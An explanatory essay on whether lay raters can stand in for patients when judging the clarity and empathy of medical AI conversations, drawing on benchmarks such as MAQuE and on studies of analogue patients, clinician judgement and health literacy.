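# Using lay raters in place of patients to judge how medical AI communicates

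## What lay raters do in tests of medical AI

Patient-facing AI is software whose questions or answers patients read for themselves. It might explain a test result, advise someone about a rash, or interview a patient before an appointment. Most current systems run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then hold a written conversation. Developers need to know whether the medical content is correct, and whether an ordinary person can follow the conversation and would tolerate it. For the second question, they often use lay raters, people without medical training who read the conversations and judge them. How much these judgements prove depends on who the raters are, what they read, and what the developers ask them.

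### How an AI takes a history

Taking a history means asking a patient about the present complaint, past illnesses, medicines, family and habits. Patients seldom volunteer all of this. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) contrasts the questions patients type with those in medical licensing exams. Exam questions are long and include everything needed to reach the one right answer, whereas patients' questions are short, use everyday words and often leave out facts needed to answer them. Someone then has to ask for those facts.

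AMIE, a research system from Google, is a good example of how a medical AI questions patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults chat with it in the days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. AMIE first establishes rapport and asks for the main complaint. After that it has no fixed script, and it generates each question from a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a note of what information is still missing. It asks further questions to narrow down the diagnoses, and repeats its summary so that the patient can correct it. It offers possible diagnoses only after these steps, wording them tentatively, for the patient to discuss with the doctor. Finally, it checks that the patient has understood and takes any last questions.

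Everything after the first question depends on the patient's answers, which can change with the wording of the questions. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) describes an unpublished study in which she interviewed 40 people about their headaches. They believed they were taking part in market research. Those asked "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?" reported an average of 2.2 headaches a week, while those who heard "occasionally" in place of "frequently" reported 0.7. Someone taking a history could draw different conclusions from each figure.

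In the best-known medical case, changing one word in a physician's question reduced patients' unmet concerns. John Heritage and colleagues studied 20 American family physicians and 224 patients with acute complaints for *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007). After a patient explained the main problem, the physician asked either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something else". The "something" version eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, which were problems that patients had listed on a form beforehand but that the visit didn't address. The "anything" version had no detectable benefit. Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything", according to a US government summary, *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*.

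The British study *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns* did not find the same thing. Leydon, Stuart and colleagues recruited 320 patients of 21 general practitioners, and the choice between "any" and "some" seemed to make no difference to how many concerns came up. This is weak evidence against the American result. Leydon and colleagues designed the study to find out whether a full trial was practicable and gave only descriptive statistics. Only 9 of 252 patients left with a planned concern unspoken, so a better question could have improved little. The British doctors also used a different and rather stilted sentence ("Are there some other concerns…"). Still, the two studies together suggest that nobody can tell how much a wording matters without trying it on patients.

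### Who can judge the conversation

Lay raters judge medical conversations they took no part in, usually by reading a finished transcript. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and found that lay raters were used mainly in tests of patient-facing systems, where researchers want judges who resemble the users. In an early example, the evaluation of Med-PaLM, a Google medical model, five people in India without a medical background judged how helpful and actionable the answers were.

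An analogue patient is a lay rater who is asked to imagine being the patient. The method predates language models. *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research* (van Vliet, van der Wall and colleagues, 2012) reviewed studies in which healthy people or patients watched videotaped consultations while putting themselves in the patient's place. In one study, 123 breast cancer survivors and 87 healthy women watched either a standard video of a doctor discussing treatment options or a version with added compassion. *Creating and administering video vignettes for a study examining the communication of diagnostic uncertainty*, a methods paper, describes analogue patients as people who watch or read an interaction.

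Actors go further and take part in the consultation, so researchers can give every doctor the same patient. In the Dutch study *Clinicians' tolerance for uncertainty and communication about uncertainty with older adults*, the same experienced actor played the same scripted older man for every resident physician, and the researchers then coded how each resident communicated. Actors can also do the judging. In two British studies that van Vliet and colleagues reviewed, actors watched recordings of their own consultations with psychiatry trainees and rated the trainees' skills. Unlike a lay rater, an actor has had to answer the doctor's questions, though about someone else's symptoms.

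Real patients answer questions about their own health and have to live with the consequences. In the Boston study by Brodeur and colleagues, patients filled in questionnaires about AMIE right after chatting with it. Three physicians from a panel of eight later judged each transcript. On the criteria that both groups used, the physicians tended to rate AMIE higher than the patients did.

Clinicians do most of the rating in this field. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies, 56 of which used only clinicians as raters. Nine mixed clinicians with others, such as patients, students or laypeople. Some teams had clinicians judge whether a text was comprehensible or empathetic, which Yang and colleagues regard as a mismatch between the rater and the quality being rated.

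The last kind of judge is automated: a language model that scores each conversation using written instructions. Most large benchmarks now depend on an automated judge because it can score thousands of conversations.

### What a judge can judge

Tam and colleagues' review lists 17 qualities that researchers ask about, and six matter most here. Clarity means that the reader can easily understand the conversation. Empathy means recognising and responding to the feelings in what the patient writes. A series of questions is coherent if they follow on from one another, do not contradict what the patient has said, and do not ask for the same thing twice. Accuracy means factual correctness, completeness means covering everything important to the patient's problem, and safety means not leading the patient into harm.

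Lay raters are well placed to judge clarity and empathy, because these concern how words affect a reader. They can also judge coherence mostly from the transcript, since anyone can notice a repeated question. They are badly placed to judge accuracy, completeness and safety, which depend on facts outside the transcript. A clinical error may be a false statement, unsafe advice, or the omission of a necessary question or warning, and a rater who doesn't know what should have been included won't notice the omission.

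Studies also use the same name for different qualities. Yang and colleagues found studies that all rated "usefulness" but defined it so differently that the reviewers had to classify it as relevance in some cases and as completeness or clarity in others. Anyone reading a result should therefore check what question the raters saw.

### Validity and reliability

Suppose a furniture company sits seven people at a table with the assembly leaflet for a bookcase and asks how clear it is. Nearly all of them call it very clear, and a second panel of seven gives nearly the same verdict. The rating is highly reliable, meaning that a different panel of similar raters produces the same result. But a third of the customers who take the bookcase home fit the back panel the wrong way round.

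Validity is the degree to which a rating measures what people take it to measure, so it depends on how the rating is used. The company's rating was reliable, and it was a valid measure of how the leaflet looks to somebody sitting at a table. But if the company took it as a sign that customers could follow the leaflet, the rating had poor validity, and its reliability could not make up for that. Without reliability, though, there is little to interpret, because if the second panel had contradicted the first, the ratings would have reflected the panels more than the leaflet.

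Research on analogue patients splits validity in two. Internal validity concerns whether viewers notice the difference that the researchers built in, for example whether the version with more empathy strikes them as more empathetic. External validity concerns whether the findings carry over to patients in real care. (The word "reliability" needs some care too. Yang and colleagues use it for whether a model's answers deserve trust, which is a separate matter from whether raters agree.)

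### How MAQuE used its seven raters

The Medical Agent Questioning Evaluation (MAQuE) is a benchmark, a standard test that developers can use to compare models. Gong, Wang and colleagues built it (*The Dialogue That Heals*, 2025) because most earlier tests scored the final diagnosis and measured little about the conversation that led to it.

In MAQuE, the model under test plays the doctor. Another language model, GPT-4o-Mini, plays the patient, working from one of nearly 3,000 case files that the team had split into separate facts. The simulated patient reveals at most three facts per turn. It may speak vaguely or colloquially, misunderstand a question with several parts, or express worry or frustration. The doctor model should ask one question at a time and has at most ten rounds. GPT-5 always makes the diagnosis from the transcript, so that the tested model's diagnostic knowledge cannot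 make up for weak questioning.

Gong and colleagues score whether the questioning leads to the right diagnosis, how much relevant information it draws out, how competent the dialogue is, how efficient it is, and what the experience is like for the patient. They measure patient experience by clarity and empathy, and dialogue competence by coherence and "adherence", which means staying in the role of a doctor who only asks questions. GPT-4o-Mini, which also plays the patient, rates each conversation from 1 to 5 on these four qualities, using written guidance. The criteria for clarity are simple wording without jargon, an obvious meaning and natural language.

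The scores that MAQuE publishes for clarity and empathy therefore come from a language model. Gong and colleagues used human raters only to check whether the automated judge could stand in for people. They recruited seven, all with long experience of language models and none with medical expertise. In each comparison, a rater saw two question histories side by side and marked Left, Tie or Right for each quality. The raters judged 208 conversations from four models: GPT-5-Chat, DeepSeek-V3, Baichuan-M2-32B and a medical version of Llama called UltraMedical. The automated scores matched the human judgements most closely for empathy and least closely for clarity.

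Gong and colleagues chose people without medical training to "simulate the experience of a patient interacting with a medical system". This reasoning is sound up to a point, because a physician who reads "any dyspnoea on exertion?" may not notice the jargon, while a lay rater will struggle with it much as a patient would.

The seven raters read conversations in which a language model had answered the questions, which is easier than answering them as a patient. A patient asked "Is the pain sharp or dull?" has to work out what they feel, which may be unclear, and may be frightened while doing so. A rater only has to recognise that the question is sensible, and if the reply is also on the page, can use it to work out what an awkward question meant. The published description of the task doesn't mention any instruction to imagine being the patient, so the seven were ordinary lay raters rather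 than analogue patients, although analogue patients would have suited the stated purpose better.

### Four claims that a clarity result might support

Other researchers already use the MAQuE benchmark. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which introduces a model for medical consultations, includes MAQuE results and describes the benchmark's patient experience dimension as "focusing on clarity and empathy". A reader could interpret a patient experience score in any of four ways.

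The most modest claim is that the questions are clear to these raters. The design provides direct evidence on this, but Left, Tie and Right are only comparisons, so a model can win every pair and still be confusing if its rivals are worse. A tie may mean that both were very good or that both were very bad. The researchers would need to have raters score each conversation on its own to show that the questions are clear, not just clearer than another model's. They would also need to report how far the seven raters agreed with one another, as a first indication of whether another seven would say the same.

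It is a bigger claim to say that the questions are clear to patients, and it needs raters who resemble those patients. People who spend a lot of time with chatbots may not. In the Boston study, 38% of the patients used a chatbot less than once a month or never. The claim also needs a check of what raters understood, such as asking them to rephrase or answer a question, because someone can find a question clear and still misread it.

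Lay ratings are even weaker evidence of whether the questions are good for patients, as the one-word trial suggests. Lay raters comparing "Is there anything else you want to address?" with the "something" version would presumably find both clear and mark Tie, yet among the American patients one version brought out concerns that the other did not. Evidence of a benefit has to come from patients: which concerns they raise, what they understand afterwards, and whether they get suitable care. A satisfaction survey like the one in the Boston study provides some evidence from patients, though a patient can be satisfied with a conversation that missed the problem.

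Evidence that the questions are clinically sound has to come from clinician raters or from a trustworthy list of what a good history should cover. MAQuE rightly does not ask its lay raters to judge this. Instead, it checks the diagnosis and measures the share of facts in the case file that the questions brought out, which was less than 40% even for the best model. *MedDDC-Eval* (2026), a newer consultation benchmark, uses medical expertise earlier, when the test is being written. Fifteen medical annotators drafted parts of the test from actual cases, rated the importance of each item and reviewed the items for clinical relevance, and the team settled their disagreements before fixing the final version.

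## The case for lay raters and how closely they match patients

Researchers usually ask lay raters about clarity because they expect clinicians to overlook jargon. This is an example of the curse of knowledge, the idea that people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, but the evidence for it is mixed. Real patients are also difficult to recruit and tend to give their own doctor top marks. Any number of lay raters can judge a conversation that had only one patient, and researchers can show them a badly handled consultation without anyone's care suffering.

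### Whether clinicians misjudge what others understand

In *Two-Pronged Human Evaluation of ChatGPT Self-Correction in Radiology Report Simplification*, Yang, Cherian and Vucetic (2024) assumed that the curse of knowledge affects how experts judge clarity, so they had a radiologist check the facts and eight computer-science students with no medical training judge how understandable the texts were. The texts were 40 sentences from hospital radiology reports and four rewrites of each by ChatGPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. One rewrite came from a plain instruction and one from an instruction to reason first. The other two added self-correction, in which copies of the model playing a radiologist and a patient criticised the draft.

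Usefully, the team also asked the radiologist whether laypeople would understand each sentence, so the guesses can be set beside the students' own ratings.

| Version of the sentence | Radiologist's guess (1–5) | Students' rating (1–4) | Guess and rating, rescaled to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 1.50 | 1.80 | 13 and 27 |
| Plain instruction | 3.10 | 2.48 | 53 and 49 |
| Plain instruction, self-corrected | 4.20 | 3.23 | 80 and 74 |
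| Reason first | 4.38 | 3.34 | 84 and 78 |
| Reason first, self-corrected | 4.58 | 3.60 | 89 and 87 |

The radiologist ranked the five versions in the same order as the students. On a common scale, the radiologist's guesses were all within about 14 points of the students' ratings. The largest error was expecting the original sentences to be harder than the students found them, which is the opposite of what the curse of knowledge would predict. But this was only one radiologist, and it isn't hard to tell a raw report from a plain-language rewrite. The question also told the radiologist to think about laypeople, which a clinician asked only "Is this clear?" may not do.

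The students' ratings were also an imperfect measure of understanding. Self-correcting the plain rewrites raised the students' self-rated understanding from 2.48 to 3.23. But when they guessed how serious each finding was, they picked the right severity level 39% of the time with both versions, although their wrong guesses were closer with the self-corrected one. The radiologist had estimated how well the students would feel they understood, which only partly matched how well they did understand.

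*Evaluating Expert-Layperson Agreement in Identifying Jargon Terms in Electronic Health Record Notes* (Lalor, Levy and colleagues, 2024) found that experts marked more terms as jargon than laypeople did, but missed few of the terms that several laypeople marked. Six annotators with advanced degrees in medicine, nursing or biomedical research read 20 sentences from hospital notes and marked the terms they thought laypeople wouldn't know, while 270 online workers marked the terms they themselves didn't know. The experts marked 59% of the 325 terms, and the workers marked 26% on average. The experts caught 92% of the terms that at least three workers had marked.

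This counts against the idea that experts can't see jargon, but the six were writing a dictionary for patients who read at a fourth- to seventh-grade level, so they had more reason to include a doubtful word than a doctor has to flag one in the middle of a consultation. Overconfidence among the workers may also explain some of the gap. Patients often misunderstand words like "benign" even when they say they know them, according to *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents' Use of Jargon* (2026).

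The evidence against using clinicians as raters comes mostly from studies in which they assess their own patients. *The Agreement between Patients' and Healthcare Professionals' Assessment of Patients' Health Literacy* (Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt, 2020) reviewed seven studies that compared professionals' estimates of patients' health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information) with the patients' results on a test or questionnaire. In six of the seven, professionals overestimated health literacy for 22% to 58% of patients. Underestimates were less common, at 5% to 29%. In one study, a reading test identified problems in 41% of patients, while the doctors thought 90% were fine.

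More recent work makes the direction of the error less certain. *Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals' Estimations of Health Literacy and Numeracy of Patients* (Allen, Ghoora and colleagues, 2024) reports 36 staff estimates for 31 patients at a London weight-loss surgery clinic. Staff got health literacy right 22 times, and 10 of their 14 mistakes were underestimates. They did much worse on numeracy, the ability to use numbers, with 5 correct estimates and 23 that were too high. The numeracy errors matter for any AI that talks about doses or risks, though the sample is tiny.

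Physicians in Japan also overestimated the public's familiarity with some terms and underestimated it with others. *Public Awareness of Medical Research Terminology in Japan* (Kamisato, Hong and Okubo, 2023) compared 275 physicians' estimates of how many people had heard of 11 research terms with a survey of 1,002 members of the public. The physicians guessed too high for "placebo", "cohort study" and "double-blind study", and about right for four other terms, including "informed consent". They guessed far too low for "ethical review board". About 80% of people in their sixties and seventies had heard of it, but the physicians' average guess was under half. The physicians also expected people under 60 to know every term better than older people did, but this was true only of "placebo".

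Clinicians seem to judge reasonably well whether a layperson would understand a particular word or sentence when asked about it. They do worse at judging what a particular patient understands, and probably worse again when nobody has raised the question. *Identifying Facilitators and Inhibitors of Shared Understanding* (2024), which observed doctors in acute hospital settings, found that patients had often misinterpreted what the doctor told them about the diagnosis, and that many of the doctors seemed unaware of it. A developer who can only get clinician raters should therefore ask them to predict what a layperson would understand, rather than how clear they find the text themselves.

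Clinicians tend to find a text clearer than patients do, but the difference can be small. *Use of the Online Portal "Embryotox" in Routine Health Care* (2026) reports 14,562 ratings, from 0 to 10, of how comprehensible visitors found a portal about medicines in pregnancy. Physicians averaged 9.39 and patients 8.80. The gap was nearly three times as large between patients with an academic degree, who averaged 8.92, and those without a school-leaving certificate, who averaged 7.29. On these figures, replacing a physician with a graduate who has no medical training would hardly bring a panel closer to the patients who struggle most.

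### Patients who give their doctor top marks

Asking patients instead of lay raters takes a lot of work, as a study in English general practice shows. For *Rating Communication in GP Consultations* (2016), Burt, Abel and colleagues needed video recordings of 28 consultations in which the patient had rated at least one aspect of the doctor's communication as less than good. Nationally, 94% of patients rate every aspect as good or very good. The team therefore went to practices whose communication scores were in the bottom quarter and approached patients as they arrived. By the time the team had enough recordings, 529 patients had taken part. About three in ten eligible patients had not, and those who declined often cited the nature of their medical problem, so the most sensitive consultations are probably missing.

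The researchers then chose the 28 consultations with the lowest patient scores and 28 at random from those where every answer was good or very good. Although half the sample was chosen for low scores, the most common score was 100 out of 100, which 21 of the 56 patients gave.

Patients have reasons to rate their care generously. In earlier interview studies cited by Burt and colleagues, users of mental health services made allowances for poor care and avoided giving negative scores, and people having orthopaedic surgery described their experiences favourably because they depended on the staff. A lay rater has less to lose by giving a low score than a patient who will need the same doctor again.

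One of the better arguments for analogue patients is that they avoid a ceiling effect, in which most scores pile up at the top of a scale and it can no longer separate the good from the very good. Van Vliet and colleagues converted 64 average ratings from 20 of the 34 studies in their review to a scale from 0 to 100, and the overall mean was 54. An earlier meta-analysis of real patients' satisfaction had found a mean of 80.

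The two groups judged different doctors, which weakens the comparison between 54 and 80. Many of the videos came from experiments whose scripts deliberately made a doctor cold, controlling or unsure, and any sensible viewer would rate those doctors lower. Van Vliet and colleagues report a fairer comparison, in which both groups rated the same visits. The patients' mean was 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the analogue patients' mean was 4.0. On a scale from 0 to 100, those means are 96 and 60, so the patients still gave higher ratings.

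Analogue patients give lower scores, which leaves room on the scale for a better consultation to score higher. Those lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Analogue patients may be too harsh, since they have no relationship with the doctor and did not get the help that the patient came for.

Another problem with taking patients' opinions as the truth is that patients may feel better informed than they are. *Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment* (2026) reports a survey of cancer patients across Europe that compared how well informed they felt with what they reported knowing. Of the 985 patients who answered both questions, 254 felt they had received enough information about their treatment options but also said their oncologist had never discussed combining treatments. A combination may not have been suitable for some of them.

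### Many viewers, and consultations nobody should have

A consultation has one patient, whose score reflects both the doctor's behaviour and the patient's own mood and standards. Researchers can average several lay raters' scores for the same conversation, which reduces the effect of any one rater's mood. In *Video-based communication assessment for weight management counseling training in medical residents*, 10 to 22 analogue patients recruited online rated each response a trainee doctor recorded.

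Averaging removes the quirks of individual raters but not a bias they share. Van Vliet and colleagues describe a study in which 12 students rated 20-second silent clips of doctors, and their ratings were unrelated to the satisfaction of the patients in the clips. The reviewers suspect the reason was the age difference between the students and the elderly patients. Another 12 students would probably have produced the same result.

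Lay raters also make it possible to study bad communication, since few ethics committees would let a doctor act worried while giving patients real test results. In a 1992 experiment that van Vliet and colleagues include, 40 healthy women at high risk of breast cancer watched a doctor present an ambiguous mammogram, either with visible worry or without. Those who saw the worried version were more anxious, thought the situation was more severe, and remembered less. Because only the doctor's manner differed, the researchers could attribute these effects to it. That would be harder in ordinary care, where doctors who look worried often have worrying news.

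Probably the strongest reason to use lay raters for medical AI is that they can read the worst conversations before patients do. A developer needs to know how an early version comes across when it is curt or confusing, and it would be wrong to test that on people who are ill. But lay raters can't establish that a reply would be harmless to a frightened person, and fear affects understanding as well as mood. Some of the patients interviewed for *Medical information and decision-making in palliative cancer* (2026) had been too distressed to take in a detailed explanation.

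### How closely analogue patients match real ones

Analogue patients mostly like the same things as patients in general, which is some evidence for the method. Van Vliet and colleagues found that viewers preferred doctors who were warm, listened and took account of the patient's point of view, which is consistent with research on real patients. For acute physical complaints, however, viewers preferred a more directive doctor. A review of studies of real patients had also found that a patient-centred style may not be best for purely physical problems. In two experiments about cancer, survivors and people without cancer perceived the videos similarly.

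The clearest mismatch concerned bad news. In one study, 527 students watched medical students deliver an HIV diagnosis and disliked it when the speaker gave or asked for information. Patients mostly value information at such moments, although van Vliet and colleagues add that patients also often report getting too much of it. Viewers may want the doctor to stop talking and be kind because, unlike patients, they don't have to decide what to do next.

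Two groups can share a general preference for warmth and still disagree about which of two doctors was warm. None of the 34 studies had given the same measure to both the patients in the recordings and the analogue patients who watched them. *Can naive viewers put themselves in the patients' shoes?* (Blanch-Hartigan, Hall and colleagues, 2013) did so, using 46 recorded visits whose patients had already filled in a 15-item satisfaction scale. The 216 analogue patients watched the recordings and rated their own satisfaction as if they had been the patient.

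The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.29. A correlation of 0 means knowing one score doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means the scores lie on a straight line. Among patients who were less than perfectly satisfied, the correlation was 0.65.

A ceiling on patients' scores can produce this sort of difference. Suppose ten patients would privately score their consultations 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and lay raters give the same scores. The correlation is 1. If the patients' form only goes up to 4, the three least happy patients tick 1, 2 and 3, and the other seven all tick 4. The lay raters still score those seven consultations differently, but the patients' scores for them are now identical, so the correlation falls to 0.79 even though nobody's opinion has changed.

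The same arithmetic shows that a ceiling can't fully explain the correlation of 0.29. If nine of the ten patients gave the top mark, the correlation would still be 0.52. The further drop to 0.29 requires some real disagreement or a lot of random error. Disagreement among the analogue patients explains little of that drop, because the average of four viewers had a reliability of 0.70, and the standard correction for that raises 0.29 only to about 0.35.

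A supporter of the method would start with the correlation of 0.65. Leaving out the happiest patients narrows the range of scores, which normally weakens a correlation, but here the correlation more than doubled. That would make sense if many of the perfect scores reflected politeness more than the visit itself. Analogue patients' satisfaction also predicted trained coders' scores for the doctor's patient-centredness better than real patients' satisfaction did. On this reading, the lay viewers' ratings were a more sensitive measure than the patients' own.

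The correlation of 0.29 covers all patients, and it means that analogue patients' scores account for about 8% of the variation in real patients' satisfaction. The 0.65 applies only to patients who were less than perfectly satisfied, and nobody designing a study knows in advance who they will be. Judging by its significance level, the 0.65 rests on only about 20 patients, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.85. The interval for 0.29 is about 0 to 0.54. The agreement with the coders is also less impressive than it seems. Coders and analogue patients both watch from outside, so they may agree about what a camera can record and both miss what the patient felt.

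Lay viewers are poor at predicting a patient's satisfaction, so someone who wants to know whether a particular patient went home satisfied should ask that patient. If the aim is to compare how doctors communicate, the patient's score is itself a doubtful measure, and a weak correlation with it isn't strong evidence against using lay raters. Blanch-Hartigan and colleagues conclude that the method is valid, which seems fair for comparing doctors but too generous as a general conclusion.

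In Burt and colleagues' study of English consultations, four physicians who taught communication skills scored each of the 56 recordings in 12 areas, such as gathering information and building the relationship. Their average scores correlated with the patients' scores at 0.29, the same figure as for the untrained viewers. The match is partly luck, since the countries, scales and ways of choosing consultations all differed, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, it suggests that a weak correlation with patients' scores is not specific to lay raters.

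When the physicians rated communication as good, the patients nearly always agreed, but they agreed less often when the physicians' scores were low. In the third of consultations that the physicians scored lowest, the patients' scores ranged from poor to very good. Of the 19 patients in this group, 11 gave fewer than 75 points out of 100 and 8 gave 75 or more.

Burt and colleagues offer two explanations. The form may have lacked a high enough answer, so patients who would have ticked "excellent" for the best visits could only tick "very good", the same as for merely good ones. This would explain the results only if patients really thought better of the weaker consultations than the physicians did. Alternatively, some patients may have recognised poor communication but couldn't bring themselves to mark it down. They find this more plausible, though their data can't settle it. The difference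 matters when designing a form, because adding "excellent" would help with the first problem but wouldn't make patients more willing to criticise.

Averaging scores from many patients can make up for some of this reluctance. Burt and colleagues simulated 100 doctors of varying skill. Patients of a skilled doctor always gave high scores, while patients of an unskilled one gave anything from low to perfect. Scores and skill were only weakly related with one patient per doctor, but the correlation rose to 0.97 when scores were averaged over 30 patients per doctor. The simulation assumes that a doctor communicates equally well every time and is meant only as an illustration. But it explains why patient surveys can rank doctors usefully even though a high average doesn't prove that a doctor communicates well. It also means that a single patient's score, which is all that Blanch-Hartigan and colleagues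 had for each visit, is hard for any rater to match.

### From videos of doctors to text from an AI

The correlations of 0.29 and 0.65 are for satisfaction with a human doctor, so they don't estimate how closely lay raters match patients when rating the clarity of a chatbot's question. There are reasons to think that correlation could be either higher or lower.

Much of what the video studies tested, such as whether a doctor nodded, leaned back or looked concerned, cannot appear in text. Some studies even showed viewers clips with the sound off. Van Vliet and colleagues also attribute the method's success partly to the way people pick up emotions from watching others. A rater reading a transcript has no face to watch, and in a benchmark like MAQuE, where a language model writes the patient's lines, there was no patient feeling anything. Raters of text therefore have to rely more on the instruction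 to imagine being the patient.

Text is easier than video in one respect, because a lay rater reading a chat sees exactly the words the patient saw, while a rater watching a video sees from a camera's position a consultation that the patient experienced in the room. With a chat, any difference between their judgements must come from the readers and their situation: their health, their vocabulary, and whether the answer matters to them.

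Vocabulary probably matters more in text than it did in the videos, because a reader can't see from anyone's expression that a term is harmless. It may also be where AI systems differ most. In *Comparative Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Orthodontic Patient Communication* (2026), every model scored highest on empathy and on giving the patient something to do, and lowest on terminology, where the models also differed most. The analogue patient studies mostly asked about warmth, trust and satisfaction, so they give little guidance on how well lay raters judge terminology.

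The argument that patients are poor raters because they give top marks may be weaker for AI. Patients who depend on a doctor have a reason to be polite that hardly applies to software. In the Boston study of Google's AMIE, patients tended to give lower scores than the physicians did, the reverse of the English pattern. If patients are willing to criticise a chatbot, one of the main reasons for replacing them with lay raters no longer applies.

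Patients are also easier to use as judges of text than of consultations. A consultation with a doctor happens once, but a developer can show the same written answer to 30 patients and average their scores, which removes much of the noise that affected the video comparisons. This works for a fixed answer or a single question. In a longer conversation, each patient's replies change what comes next, so other patients can only read it as onlookers.

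Reliability figures don't transfer either. The four physicians in the English study reached a reliability of 0.77 largely because the consultations differed a lot. Conversations written by one AI model, or by several good ones, may be much more alike. If the variance between conversations were a quarter as large and the four physicians disagreed as much as before, their reliability would be only about 0.46.

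A developer whose system is already in use with patients can measure directly how closely lay raters match them. Patients rate their own conversations, lay raters read the same transcripts, and both groups answer the same question about clarity, on a scale with enough high options that most ratings fall below the maximum. Estimating a correlation of about 0.3 to within 0.1 takes roughly 320 conversations, so the study has to be much larger than the one with 46 visits.

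## Choosing raters who resemble the intended patients

A developer whose system has no patients yet can't compare lay ratings with patients' ratings, so choosing suitable raters matters a great deal. "Without medical training" is a weak criterion because it only describes what raters lack. A healthy 26-year-old programmer meets it, and so does a retired bus driver with heart failure who left school at 15, but the two may well disagree about whether a question is clear.

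Some of this disagreement is harmless. If the programmer scores every conversation a point higher than the bus driver would, the programmer can still tell which of two models is clearer. The disagreement matters when the gap between the models depends on who is reading. For example, if one model asks whether the patient takes water tablets and another asks about diuretics, a rater who knows both terms will rate them equally clear, while the bus driver may understand only the first.

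### Health literacy and education

Raters who read well will probably rate text as clearer than patients would. The best evidence comes from tests of NoteAid, software that adds plain-language definitions to medical notes. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of NoteAid in a Community Hospital Setting*, Lalor, Hu and colleagues (2021) gave the same comprehension test to 200 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and to 174 people in the waiting room of a Massachusetts hospital (141 patients with diabetes and 33 companions). For each of 14 questions, participants read a passage from a medical record and chose which of three statements was closest in meaning to the part in bold. About half of each group saw NoteAid's definitions.

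| | Crowd workers | Hospital participants |
|---|---|---|
| Aged under 35 | 59% | 16% |
| Aged 55 or over | 5% | 51% |
| High school education or less | 26% | 45% |
| Bachelor's or master's degree | 55% | 34% |
| Average score without definitions | 75.6% | 64.6% |
| Average score with definitions | 83.0% | 72.7% |

The crowd workers did better without definitions than the hospital participants did with them. The raw scores understate the gap between the groups, because a person who knows nothing will get a third of the answers right by guessing. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know, then without definitions the crowd workers knew about 63% of the answers and the hospital participants about 47%.

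Health literacy may not explain all of this. The crowd workers took the test unsupervised and could have looked up answers, while research staff supervised the hospital participants. On the other hand, the researchers recruited only people who could read English and were comfortable with a tablet, so the patients who would struggle most with a chatbot were missing from the hospital group too.

The same results give some support for using lay raters to compare two systems. Definitions raised scores by 7.4 percentage points among the crowd workers and 8.1 among the hospital participants. A team that tested only crowd workers would have correctly concluded that NoteAid helps, but would have misjudged how much patients understand. The two gains may be less similar than they look, because the confidence interval allows them to differ by 8 or 9 points in either direction, which is as large as the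 gains themselves.

Crowd workers chosen to match the patients' level of education could still read much better than the patients do. In the hospital group, people with no more than a high school education scored significantly lower than those with a bachelor's or master's degree. Among the crowd workers, education made no detectable difference. Lalor and colleagues found a similar pattern in their jargon study. They recruited 90 crowd workers at each of three levels of education, and the groups marked 25.3%, 25.3% and 26.3% of the medical terms as unknown. People who choose to earn money by reading and answering questions on a screen are probably better readers than others who left school at the same age.

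Few workers on these panels have low health literacy. Only 12 of the 270 workers in the jargon study said they often or always needed help to read material from a doctor or pharmacy. In *Improving Electronic Health Record Note Comprehension With NoteAid*, an earlier test of NoteAid, Lalor, Woolf and Yu (2019) found that every crowd worker scored in the top band of a standard health literacy test. A 2003 national survey put about 36% of American adults in its "basic" or "below basic" bands. The measures differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but crowd workers don't represent the third of the public with the lowest health literacy.

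Including weak readers doesn't guarantee that their ratings will show what they don't understand. In the jargon study, the ten workers who often needed help marked 30.9% of terms as unknown, more than average, but the two who always needed help marked only 17.7%. Those two may have misread some terms without noticing, though a sample of two is weak evidence.

### Age, language and experience of illness

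Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, collected lay ratings of how doctors talked to men with prostate cancer. The conversations came from an American clinical trial with 51 patients, all Black or White, and 14 doctors. The team cut the transcripts into 12-turn extracts and recruited 594 untrained people through Prolific, an online research panel. Each person read 15 extracts while imagining they were the patient, and rated the doctor on nine qualities, including warmth, empathy and whether the doctor "gives thorough and clear information". Afterwards the raters described their background, their trust in doctors and how often they had seen a health professional in the past year.

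Age was the strongest predictor of the ratings, followed by gender and education. The published figures show how strongly age was linked to the ratings but not whether older raters gave higher or lower ones, so nobody can use them to correct a panel that is too young. Van Vliet and colleagues suspected an age mismatch between student raters and elderly patients, but that doesn't settle the direction either.

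Age seems to matter less for understanding words. It had no significant effect on comprehension scores in the hospital study, and in the jargon study, people aged 18 to 24 marked 25.4% of terms as unknown, while people aged 65 to 74 marked 27.4%. A young panel may therefore be a bigger problem for empathy ratings than for clarity ratings. However, few of the crowd workers in these studies were over 75, an age at which eyesight and memory are more likely to interfere.

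Xu and colleagues set quotas for race and gender to get a wide range of opinions, which suited a study of disagreement. The quotas did not make the raters resemble the patients. Prostate cancer mostly affects older men, yet only about 3.5% of the ratings came from people aged 65 or over, and nearly half came from women. The team aimed for a quarter of the raters to be Asian and another quarter to be neither White, Black nor Asian, although the trial had no patients from either group. A developer who reads that a panel was "diverse" should ask whether it included people like the patients.

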